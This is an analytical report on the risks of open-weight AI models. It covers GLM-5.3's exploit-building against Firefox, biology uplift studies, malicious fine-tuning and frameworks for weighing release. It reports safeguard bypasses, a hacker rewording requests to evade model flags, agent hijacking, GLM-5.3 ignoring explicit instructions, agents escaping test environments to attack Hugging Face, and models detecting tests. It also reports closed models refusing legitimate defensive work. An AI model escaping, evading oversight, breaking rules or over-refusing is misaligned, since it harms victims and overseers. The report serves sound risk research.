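Irregular tested directly for this kind of memory by planting flaws in open-source code and asking GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had reconstructed from memory played some part in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Remembering the original code helps a model spot what someone has changed, but doesn't help it find a flaw that was already in the original. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to. Irregular has also seen closed models use remembered code. Memory could also have helped with Zhipu's score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws. That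 score beat Claude Fable 5's, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview

Anthropic published its own study of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 (14%) for Claude Mythos Preview. If both models had 410 independent attempts, the difference of 1.5 percentage points has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so it could easily be chance.

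Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the hacking abilities available to criminals, though they add that defenders can use it too. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of the researchers' tests, but the same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards switched on.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 help explain why such safeguards do so little. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak. On ten exploit-building tasks with no stated purpose, it never refused in up to 300 messages. Building an exploit looks much the same whether someone wants to test their own network or attack someone else's, so a model that refuses based only on the wording of a request will often help with both.

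Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it could gain customers and favourable rules if people came to see free Chinese models as dangerous. But the main result doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic. The Japanese institute also found a large jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, and Zhipu, whose interests are opposed to Anthropic's, reported an ExploitBench score of about 8.70, slightly higher than the institute's. Zhipu also delayed publishing the weights because of the model's hacking ability. The comparison of safeguards deserves more caution, because Anthropic was testing its own product against a competitor's.

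### Four months behind or seven?

CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind leading American models in cybersecurity, while Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months on its own index of hacking ability. Four months before GLM-5.3's release was April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. Six or seven months before was January or February, when Anthropic had not yet announced Mythos Preview. The two estimates therefore differ on whether open-weight models have caught up with the jump in ability that came with the April models.

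The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference. GLM-5.3 is especially good at building exploits, but completed only three of Irregular's 13 long scenarios. The ranking of closed models also varies by test. GPT-5.5 scores lower than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench (40.7% against 57.2%), but higher on a set of difficult hacking puzzles (70.5% against 65.6%).

How testers combine their results can also matter. CAISI's July assessment used a version of Epoch's formula without the slopes, which assumes that every task separates models equally sharply. On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success, so if one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points ahead would succeed 91% of the time. Kimi K3's position on this scale is especially uncertain because it rests on ExploitBench alone.

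Anyone deciding how quickly to fix a flaw that AI can exploit is safer planning with the shorter estimate. GLM-5.3 was roughly level with a closed model from April at building exploits, the skill that turns a published flaw into an attack.

### Six versions of Firefox

Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on software that people were using. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, adds security fixes to its public source code before it ships them to users, and describes them as ordinary improvements. Until the next update arrives, anyone who recognises such a fix knows about a flaw that users still have. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, call this period the patch gap.

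KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) describes how researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information that was public at the time. They told it to look for fixes that users didn't have yet. Without further help, the model decided which changes were security fixes and how to use them.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that Epoch tried, which included every release current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each time, it produced a web page that could steal a file, such as one containing saved passwords, from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian news item, reports that each exploit cost about $1,000 in computing and took the model 12 to 48 hours. It adds that each exploit also used an unpublished flaw that GLM-5.3 had found by itself.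 Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159, on 27 October, after Epoch reported it.

This is the strongest evidence from any of the tests, because all six versions came out after Zhipu had finished training the model, so it can't have memorised the answers, and the browser had all its normal protections. The study also shows that publishing a fix can put users at risk if the update reaches them too late.

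The same approach failed against Chrome, even after Epoch had spent about $100,000, a hundred times the cost of one Firefox exploit. A well-defended program can therefore still withstand attacks using GLM-5.3, though a stronger model might succeed. Experiments like this can show only what is possible, so finding out what attackers have done requires looking at real incidents.

### Few recorded attacks

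There is little public evidence about attacks that use open-weight models. The Japanese institute mentions a report of attackers who installed an open-weight model on cloud servers they had hijacked. This confirms that some attackers use such models and that they needn't pay for the hardware. It doesn't show whether the model let them do anything they couldn't have done without it.

In *The cyber risk discourse is broken* (6 October 2026), Nathan Lambert argued that the warnings about GLM-5.3 went beyond the evidence. Blanco reports Lambert's point that the weights had been public for more than a month and nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. This is a fair challenge to anyone who expected immediate disaster, because criminals could download the model and have strong financial motives, and security companies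 like to publicise new kinds of attack.

The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that some attacks may not show up in the record because an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no conversations on a developer's servers. Saxe expects criminals to manage teams of AI agents that break into networks and spread through them with little supervision. Anthropic has already documented somewhat similar attacks, including a spying campaign, but it could study them because the attackers used Claude, which it was hosting. Closed models may therefore dominate the record of AI-assisted attacks partly because their developers can see the attacks.

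A month without a public attribution to GLM-5.3 is decent evidence against a large wave of serious attacks using it, but weak evidence against a handful, because investigators may not notice a model's role. If they had a 10% chance of publicly tracing any one attack to GLM-5.3, there would be a 35% chance that they traced none of ten attacks, and a 4% chance that they traced none of 30. The 10% is invented, but the point holds for any low figure.

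The month also came very early, since criminals need time to build tools around a new model and victims often discover a break-in long after it happened. If another year goes by without a serious case, Lambert's argument will be much stronger. The claim is testable despite private use, because investigators can find evidence without a developer's help, for example on seized servers or in the attackers' messages.

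### Open-weight models in defence

In the best-known AI break-in of 2026, closed models from OpenAI escaped from a test environment during the summer and hacked into Hugging Face. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) lists it among several cases in which agents escaped their test environments and attacked outside systems. Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web.

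In such an emergency, defenders can give an open-weight model their logs without sending details of the break-in to another company, and no outside filter will block their work because it resembles an attack. In the Hugging Face case, a skilled team found an open-weight model useful under pressure, but the case doesn't show how the defence would have gone without one.

Other defensive tools are meant for everyday use. Zhipu launched OpenVuln alongside GLM-5.3, as a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws. Cisco has released Antares, a family of open-weight models for the same purpose. These tools could help small software projects that can't afford a closed model or don't qualify for special access to one. Closed models have also helped defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations in Project Glasswing, which got early access to Mythos Preview, found more than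 10,000 flaws in important software.

A defender who gives an AI agent access to company systems also creates a new target. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or document to try to make the agent follow them, which is called agent hijacking. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, and none worked. When software searched for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than other open-weight models but less time than American closed ones. GLM-5.3 broke explicit rules in Irregular's tests, so Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably a model keeps to its restrictions before they give it more access.

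Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that openness helps defenders because a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated and says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

Delangue's argument works best where one fix reaches everyone quickly. When Mozilla closed the flaw that GLM-5.3 had used, it protected every Firefox user who installed the update. Papadatos is right about the many organisations that run old software or need months to test an update. Finding flaws faster does little for them, and a published fix may leave them worse off if it shows attackers where to look. In the short run, a model like GLM-5.3 probably helps attackers more than defenders at hospitals, but does the opposite at well-run software companies.

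How quickly software is updated matters about as much as how capable the models are. Epoch recommends that software developers shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and avoid publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws they fix.

A column in Lawfare goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle". It says governments should prepare for a time when everyone can run a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and put their effort into securing their own and companies' systems. Trying to restrict access is less pointless than the column suggests, because GLM-5.3 is still far too large for an ordinary desktop and even a six-month delay gives defenders time to fix a lot of software. But better security is worth having whatever one thinks of open release, because nobody can recall GLM-5.3.

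Defenders can also use the test results to decide which flaws to fix first. Security teams usually have more flaws than they have time to fix, and they rank them by severity and by whether attackers already exploit them. The Japanese institute suggests also considering whether a downloadable model has exploited the flaw in tests. A company would check whether it runs the affected version, whether outsiders can reach it and whether the fix is already in place before deciding how urgent the flaw is. The institute warns against delaying a fix just because a model failed to exploit the flaw, and it hasn't yet tested whether its method leads to better priorities.

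## Biological risk and testing a model as a misuser would change it

A tester can find out whether a model can hack by running the exploit it writes. Nobody can safely test a model's help with a biological weapon that way, so researchers use substitutes, such as questions about failed experiments or trials in which volunteers do fairly safe laboratory work. Open-weight models are even harder to assess, because people will also use versions the developer never tested.

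### Why testing the released version isn't enough

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models from August 2025, show that a released model's score can be misleading. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that asks for long written answers about biological threats, on which experts score about 20%. The released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, and a tester who saw only that score might have concluded that the model knew very little. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to get better at biology, and that copy beat the experts.

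*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, defines the safety gap as the difference between a model's dangerous abilities with and without its safeguards. The gap widened with size in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models they tested, which ranged from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. These models are old now, but the pattern makes sense because a larger model has more knowledge that becomes available when its refusals are removed.

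A worst-case test therefore has to start by removing the model's refusals. Testers then need to train the model further in the dangerous field, give it tools such as a web browser, and put as much skill into getting good answers as a capable attacker would. AISI notes that auditors who see only a model's answers can't assess what people could do by modifying it. Even government tests sometimes skip this work. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in July 2026, it left the model's built-in safeguards in place, and it describes its misuse results as a lower bound.

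### Malicious fine-tuning

Wallace and colleagues use a method they call malicious fine-tuning, in which they train a model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field to see how far an attacker could get. They assumed an attacker who could not build a comparable model from scratch but had strong machine-learning skills, the ability to collect specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, and who could therefore do far more than undo refusals.

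The team applied the method to biology and cybersecurity. In biology, the team trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and worked especially on the model's weakest skill, finding mistakes in laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for experiments). It compared the altered model with human experts, with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 that doesn't refuse requests, and with three open-weight models: an updated DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

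| Test | Compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | close | 1 point better | level with Kimi K2 |
| Long answers about threats | better | worse | no clear difference |
| Mistakes in published protocols | worse | worse | slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 |
| Problems in unpublished protocols | worse | worse | clearly better |

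On four outside tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies the risks of biotechnology, the altered model did about as well as o3 on average and beat DeepSeek-R1 with a browser by 3 to 5 points. So gpt-oss stayed below o3 on most of OpenAI's own biology tests, but not clearly on SecureBio's. Its lead over other open-weight models is probably exaggerated, because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in pretraining, but gpt-oss did about as well at biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that cut.

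Further training hardly helped in cybersecurity. The altered model scored slightly higher on professional-level hacking puzzles, within the margin of error, and completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or gave up too early, problems that have little to do with hacking. Developers have improved these general skills a lot since then, and Kimi K3 has completed a different simulated attack.

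### How the study supported release

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company used the results to assess whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss to reach the "High" level in its safety framework. In biology, that level means giving novices enough extra help to create known threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was too. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. Another open-weight model already scored about as well on most tests, so OpenAI considered the marginal risk small.

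The argument from o3 is less reassuring than it sounds, because o3 was itself close to High. METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's method, notes that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except the one on finding mistakes in published protocols. The argument therefore depended heavily on one weakness that later models might not have.

### What open-weight models have reached since

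The gpt-oss scores are now out of date. In July 2025, a few weeks before gpt-oss was released, OpenAI was already treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. In general ability, GLM-5.2 roughly matches GPT-5.2, which came out five months after ChatGPT Agent. General ability isn't the same as biological ability, but in the SaferAI tests that The Next Web reports, GLM-5.2 was also only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks. Some downloadable models have therefore probably passed the point at which OpenAI began treating its own as High, and Zhipu and Moonshot have released stronger ones since.

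In April 2026, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. The model got 52% right, more than any of the human experts who had taken the test. If open-weight models lag by the usual several months, one has already reached that score or soon will.

Models differ much more in their willingness to answer than in their ability. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 open-weight and closed models from ten developers on 542 biology prompts. Some prompts are requests for information that a model should refuse to give the public, and others are harmless. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the models' results on the prompts they should refuse differed by more than 90 percentage points. The benchmark measures whether a model gives a substantive answer, not whether the answer is right.

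Some of those prompts are suitable for verified researchers but not for everyone else. The developer of an open-weight model can't tell the two groups apart, so it has to choose one policy for everybody.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so an unskilled attacker wouldn't necessarily get more useful answers by using one.

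Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. An open-weight developer with the same test results has a harder choice between withholding the weights, relying on methods such as filtering the training text, and accepting the risk.

### Answering questions and doing the work

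Two studies of novices, both using AI models from around mid-2025, show how much the result depends on whether the work is done on a computer or in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult questions and computer tasks. With AI, participants were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices using AI beat experts who had only the internet. This comparison is less convincing than the main result because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

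The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so many participants were not using them well. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, and most of the main models were closed, so a novice at that time hardly needed open weights to get such answers.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of laboratory work. For eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without safety classifiers, which makes the trial more relevant to open-weight models than a test of ordinary chatbots would be.

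Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These results show no sign that AI helped, but with so few successes, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

The partial results look somewhat better for AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues later added a combined analysis, which estimates that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped a little, and the trial can't rule out a moderate effect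 on finishing the work.

The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for routine procedures, but often recommended the wrong materials for a task that involved more design. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to hold and move things in a way that text can't.

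A model can supply instructions, but not equipment, materials or practical skill. Hong and colleagues gave every participant a fully equipped laboratory and materials. An attacker would have to obtain these without attracting attention, so the trial left out some of the hardest parts. But an attacker could also have more time than the trial's eight weeks, some training and a better model. Automation may also reduce the skill needed. GPT-5.5 did well on a SecureBio test in which models write code for a laboratory robot. The trial is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 didn't turn novices into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence about trained people using the models of late 2026.

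### Which attackers gain most from downloadable weights

A test result means little without a description of the attacker. Zhang proposes that developers write this description before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. Zhang's taxonomy describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. Wallace and colleagues were fairly specific about technical skill and money, but said little about how long the attacker could spend or how many people could help.

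The person who retrains a model also needn't be the one who uses it, so a novice may benefit from a wealthy team's work. The organisation Tech Against Terrorism found almost no guardrails when it benchmarked open-weight models that people had modified to stop refusing, according to the counter-terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026).

Zhang's attributes suggest roughly what different attackers would gain in biology:

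| Attacker | What downloadable weights add | What the attacker still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Practical answers without refusals or monitoring | Skill, materials and equipment |
| Trained biologist acting alone | Private advice outside their own speciality | Often materials, time and helpers |
| Organised group with money | The same, and the option to retrain the model | Often experienced staff |
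| State programme | Mainly secrecy | Less, as it can employ its own experts |

Novices gain the most information, but Hong and colleagues' results suggest that they can't do much with it. State programmes can use the information but need it least. The largest increase in danger probably comes from people who have some laboratory training but lack expertise in a particular field. SecureBio's conversations with GPT-5.5 fit this view. The model tended to discuss research directions but withhold practical detail, which SecureBio thinks makes it less helpful to novices, though it may still help experienced people. An open-weight model without refusals would give experienced people the practical detail too. The estimate for people with some training matters most but has the least evidence, because neither study of novices tested them.

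Open-weight models may still help state weapons programmes. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Kimi K3 scored about as high on Epoch AI's general index as closed models from that time.

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from October 2026, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has happened and look for the decisions that led to it. The paper, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur.

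Including distributors matters for open weights, because a site that shares altered copies can make an attack easier even if the original developer was careful. Falsifiable predictions are also useful, since most warnings about AI and terrorism are too vague to be proved wrong. But these predictions concern only the first such attack, which could be unusual. Even if all nine turned out right, they wouldn't show how often attacks depend on downloadable weights.

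### What a test before release can miss

Developers test a model for a few weeks, but attackers can work on the weights for years. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools simple, and that training on the biology text they had filtered out might restore more knowledge. They also tried letting several copies of the model vote on an answer, which didn't improve its biology scores, and none of the extra methods they tried in cybersecurity added more than four percentage points. These results are decent evidence about the methods of 2025, but not about tools built since. The Japanese hacking test of GLM-5.3 showed how much a better set-up can matter.

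Models can also behave differently in tests than in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to tell the two apart, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The tests are still useful because a bad result can stop a release, but a good result should count for less as the model gets closer to a dangerous level.

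Critics also object that developers judge their own releases. OpenAI, which wanted to publish gpt-oss, also chose the tests, set the threshold and made the decision. It did bring in outside reviewers, and METR made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI said it adopted nine. METR considered six of the 17 urgent and found that OpenAI had carried out five of them and part of the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it didn't share them, so outsiders can't check how close gpt-oss came to them.

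The review had other limits. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days, and it didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It also excluded better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an unpublished draft, but METR says its conclusions didn't change.

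OpenAI still disclosed far more than Zhipu did for GLM-5.2. Outsiders can repeat a developer's tests on public weights, but only after the release, when it is too late to withhold the weights if the results are worrying.

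## Weighing the risk a release adds

A worrying test result doesn't settle whether a developer should withhold a model, because people may already be able to do the same harm without it. They can use search engines, closed models and every open-weight model that is already public. The marginal risk of a release is what it adds to this:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

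Expected harm is the damage from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. The baseline is the expected harm without the release, and it can be high. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of modest skill who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models he had permission to test his targets. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its rules and Claude flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. An equally capable open-weight model would have added little to what he could do.

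The choice of baseline can decide whether a release appears to add much risk. GLM-5.3 was slightly worse than Claude Mythos Preview at building browser exploits, but much better than Kimi K3. Its release therefore gave a much more capable model for this task to a criminal who could download Kimi K3 but had no access to Mythos Preview.

### Six steps and an invented example

Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment of marginal risk into six steps. The table gives an example, with invented numbers, in which criminals attack clinics that are slow to install security updates.

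| Step | Invented example |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat: who would do what, and with what resources | Ransomware gangs that can rent servers turn published security fixes into exploits |
| 2. Estimate the existing risk | 1,000 attacks a year, each costing $1 million if it succeeds |
| 3. Assess the existing defences | Defences stop 80% of attacks, so 200 succeed |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | With the new model, the gangs make 1,500 attacks, and 300 succeed |
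| 5. Ask how easily defences can adapt | Software suppliers use the same model to fix flaws, so defences stop 84% and only 240 attacks succeed |
| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | The gangs might make only 1,200 attacks, or as many as 3,000 |

The central estimate is 40 extra successful attacks a year, or $40 million. With 1,200 attacks, 192 would succeed, and the release would slightly reduce the harm. With 3,000 attacks, 480 would succeed, 280 more than before. If the middle case has a probability of 50% and the other two have 25% each, the expected number of extra successes is:

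0.25 × (−8) + 0.5 × 40 + 0.25 × 280 = 88

The marginal risk is therefore $88 million a year. An assessor who reported only the central estimate, which covers the most likely case, would leave out more than half of it.

The example also attributes all of the improvement in defences to the release. If suppliers would have made half of that improvement with closed models anyway, 180 attacks would succeed without the release, and the central estimate would rise from 40 extra successes to 60.

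Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six didn't show that open-weight models added risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had free tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. For fake sexual images of real people, they considered the marginal risk considerable. People could already make such images with Photoshop or a Telegram bot, but open-weight image models let them depict a specific person with little skill, and many of these models could run on a phone. Nobody can recall the weights in either case, so irreversibility alone doesn't make a release dangerous.

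Their judgement on software flaws is now out of date. They knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open-weight model, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. In tests, GLM-5.3 has since built working exploits for six versions of Firefox.

Kapoor and colleagues don't offer their method as a complete way to decide on a release. It doesn't weigh benefits against risks, count what people lose if a developer withholds a model, or cover dangers nobody has thought of. Assessors also disagree about which harms to include. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, leave out the risk of humans losing control of AI systems because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, argues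 that open release does make this risk worse, since many people will run powerful open-weight models with few or no controls, however careful companies like Anthropic are with their own models.

### When every release looks small

OpenAI considered the marginal risk of gpt-oss small partly because another open-weight model already did about as well on most of OpenAI's biology tests. The developer of a slightly better model can then make the same argument by pointing to gpt-oss, and the next developer can point to that model. If each of ten releases raises the yearly harm by 10%, no single release looks alarming, but the yearly harm ends up at about 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6).

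Tse and colleagues warn of this. Their framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Zhipu. Zhipu's ExploitBench score more than doubled in about two months, from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3.

The marginal calculation still measures correctly how much one developer changes the risk by releasing one model, as long as everyone else behaves as before. It fails as a rule for all developers, because every release can pass the marginal test while the total risk keeps growing.

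A regulator could instead fix the baseline, for example at the open-weight models of January 2025, and allow at most 50% more harm than that. In the invented series, the fourth release would bring the increase to 46% and the fifth to 61%, so the fifth would exceed the limit. But a fixed baseline gradually becomes outdated. If someone has already published a model that exceeds the limit, stopping a second company from publishing an equivalent one protects hardly anybody.

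Absolute limits apply regardless of what other models can do. Tse and colleagues recommend suspending a release if the model crosses a "red line", an unacceptable outcome in a field such as biological threats or hacking. They would judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it after fine-tuning, and set the limit lower than for a closed model. Such limits are hard to set. In his April 2026 Interconnects newsletter post, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert points out that many people expected disinformation to make open release unacceptable somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-4, but it didn't.

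Tse and colleagues also account for the defences society builds in the meantime. In their framework, a model crosses the threshold when the danger from its abilities, its likely users and the places where they run it exceeds what society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous today could become acceptable once enough software is secure. If better defences cut the harm by 9% after each of the ten releases, the total would stay almost level (1.1 × 0.91 ≈ 1.00). But nobody can reliably measure society's defences, and a developer that wants to publish has a reason to be optimistic about them.

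Taking defences into account makes most sense for harms like fraud and ordinary hacking, where the damage is visible and people can adapt after each release. For a weapon that could start a pandemic, an absolute limit seems better, because the first failure could be catastrophic.

### What waiting is worth

A developer can never withdraw a model's weights after publishing them. Waiting leaves the developer free to publish later, which is valuable if it expects to learn something relevant to the decision.

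Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model would bring benefits of $10 million a month for the next three years, after which newer models would replace it. There is a 10% chance that it would also make possible an attack costing $1.5 billion. In millions of dollars, the expected value of releasing it now is:

36 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,500 = 210

The developer could also spend six months on tests that are certain to reveal the danger, if there is one, and publish the model only if it is safe. That would give up six months of benefits but prevent the attack:

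0.9 × 30 × 10 = 270

Waiting is worth $60 million more than releasing the model at once, entirely because of what somebody learns in the meantime. If the tests revealed nothing and the developer published the model anyway, the expected value would be only 30 × 10 − 150 = 150, which is worse than immediate release.

With perfect tests, waiting is better if the chance of the attack is above 5%. That threshold is lower for a more damaging attack. If the attack cost $150 billion, the threshold would be about 0.04%.

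People disagree about where the burden of proof lies. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues for permitting powerful open models by default and restricting them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Özcan and colleagues reply that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. The first view suits limited, repairable harms, and the second suits very large ones. But estimates of risk are least reliable for very large harms. Nobody can tell whether the chance of one is 1 in 2,500 or 1 in 25,000, though the decision to restrict a model may depend on the difference.

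Past delays have varied a lot in how much developers gave up and how much they learned. OpenAI took nine months to publish all of GPT-2 and found no strong evidence of misuse. Zhipu gave vetted security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. That was long enough to find and fix some flaws, but too short for most outside testing, and the American and Japanese results came later. A long delay also puts a developer at a greater disadvantage than it used to. A model that would trail the frontier by three months if released today will trail it by about nine if its developer waits six months.

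### Time to prepare

Delay can help even if nobody learns anything new about the model, because it gives defenders who have closed models a head start. Lambert, a supporter of open models, estimated that open developers take 6 to 18 months to reproduce a closed model's abilities, and called that delay "a total blessing". AISI has since measured a delay of only 4 to 7 months for hacking abilities.

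How much the time helps depends on how fast defenders fix flaws. Suppose they fix 15% of the remaining dangerous flaws each month. Then 52% are left after four months and 27% after eight, so four more months make a big difference. If they fix only 2% a month, 92% are left after four months and 85% after eight. The Stimson Center thinks the slow case is closer to the truth. Mythos is very good at finding flaws, but organisations often can't keep up with the reports they already get. The Trump administration has also proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of America's cybersecurity agency. The Stimson Center grants that restricting Mythos temporarily may have been right, but argues that work on restricting access takes attention and money away from repairs.

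The argument for delaying release is therefore strongest when defenders are using the closed model and can deliver fixes quickly, and when no other developer is about to publish an equally capable model. It is much weaker when the closed model doesn't help the people who need it. Hugging Face tried Claude Opus and Fable before it turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in. According to Brookings, an American think tank, both refused a large part of the work because their safeguards treated it as hacking. Small organisations that don't qualify for special access have this problem all the time. Once suppliers have fixed the most important flaws, or attackers have found another model that is just as good, further delay mostly withholds the benefits of release.

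In biology, a head start of four to seven months may be too short to matter. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries that capable models could help attackers weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. If he is right, that is a reason for an absolute limit on publishing such models, rather than a seven-month delay, at least until defences such as faster vaccine production exist.

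Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, is more hopeful about the long run. He expects that by the time an open-weight model becomes very dangerous, far stronger closed models will be able to find and stop anyone who misuses it. The February essay quotes this view and objects that it would require almost worldwide surveillance, which no country could set up alone. It also objects that models already offer some help with biological weapons, while closed models that can stop misuse this way don't exist yet. The objection is convincing for the next few years. After that it is harder to judge, because its strength depends on how much stronger the best closed models become than open ones.

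### If others release anyway

Four days after the US government cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5, Zhipu published GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged to be probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. In Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argues that restricting Mythos achieves little because "open models are available anyhow". Lambert adds that a country that bans open models loses influence over them, since another country will build the best ones. Tech Policy Press describes a contest in which the United States is betting on control and China on the spread of its technology.

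Even Amodei agrees that banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models wouldn't stop misuse, because the ban would be unlikely to cover criminals and terrorists. But restricting who may use a model is different from deciding whether to publish it. If a developer withholds a model that would have added $10 million of harm a month, and a competitor publishes an equal one three months later, withholding it has prevented $30 million of harm. It would have prevented more if no competitor had done so.

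The competitor's release also reduces the benefits of publishing. If users will get an equal model in three months anyway, a developer can claim credit for only three months of savings, research and independence. People who argue that a competitor will soon release an equal model often discount the harm for that reason but still count the benefits in full.

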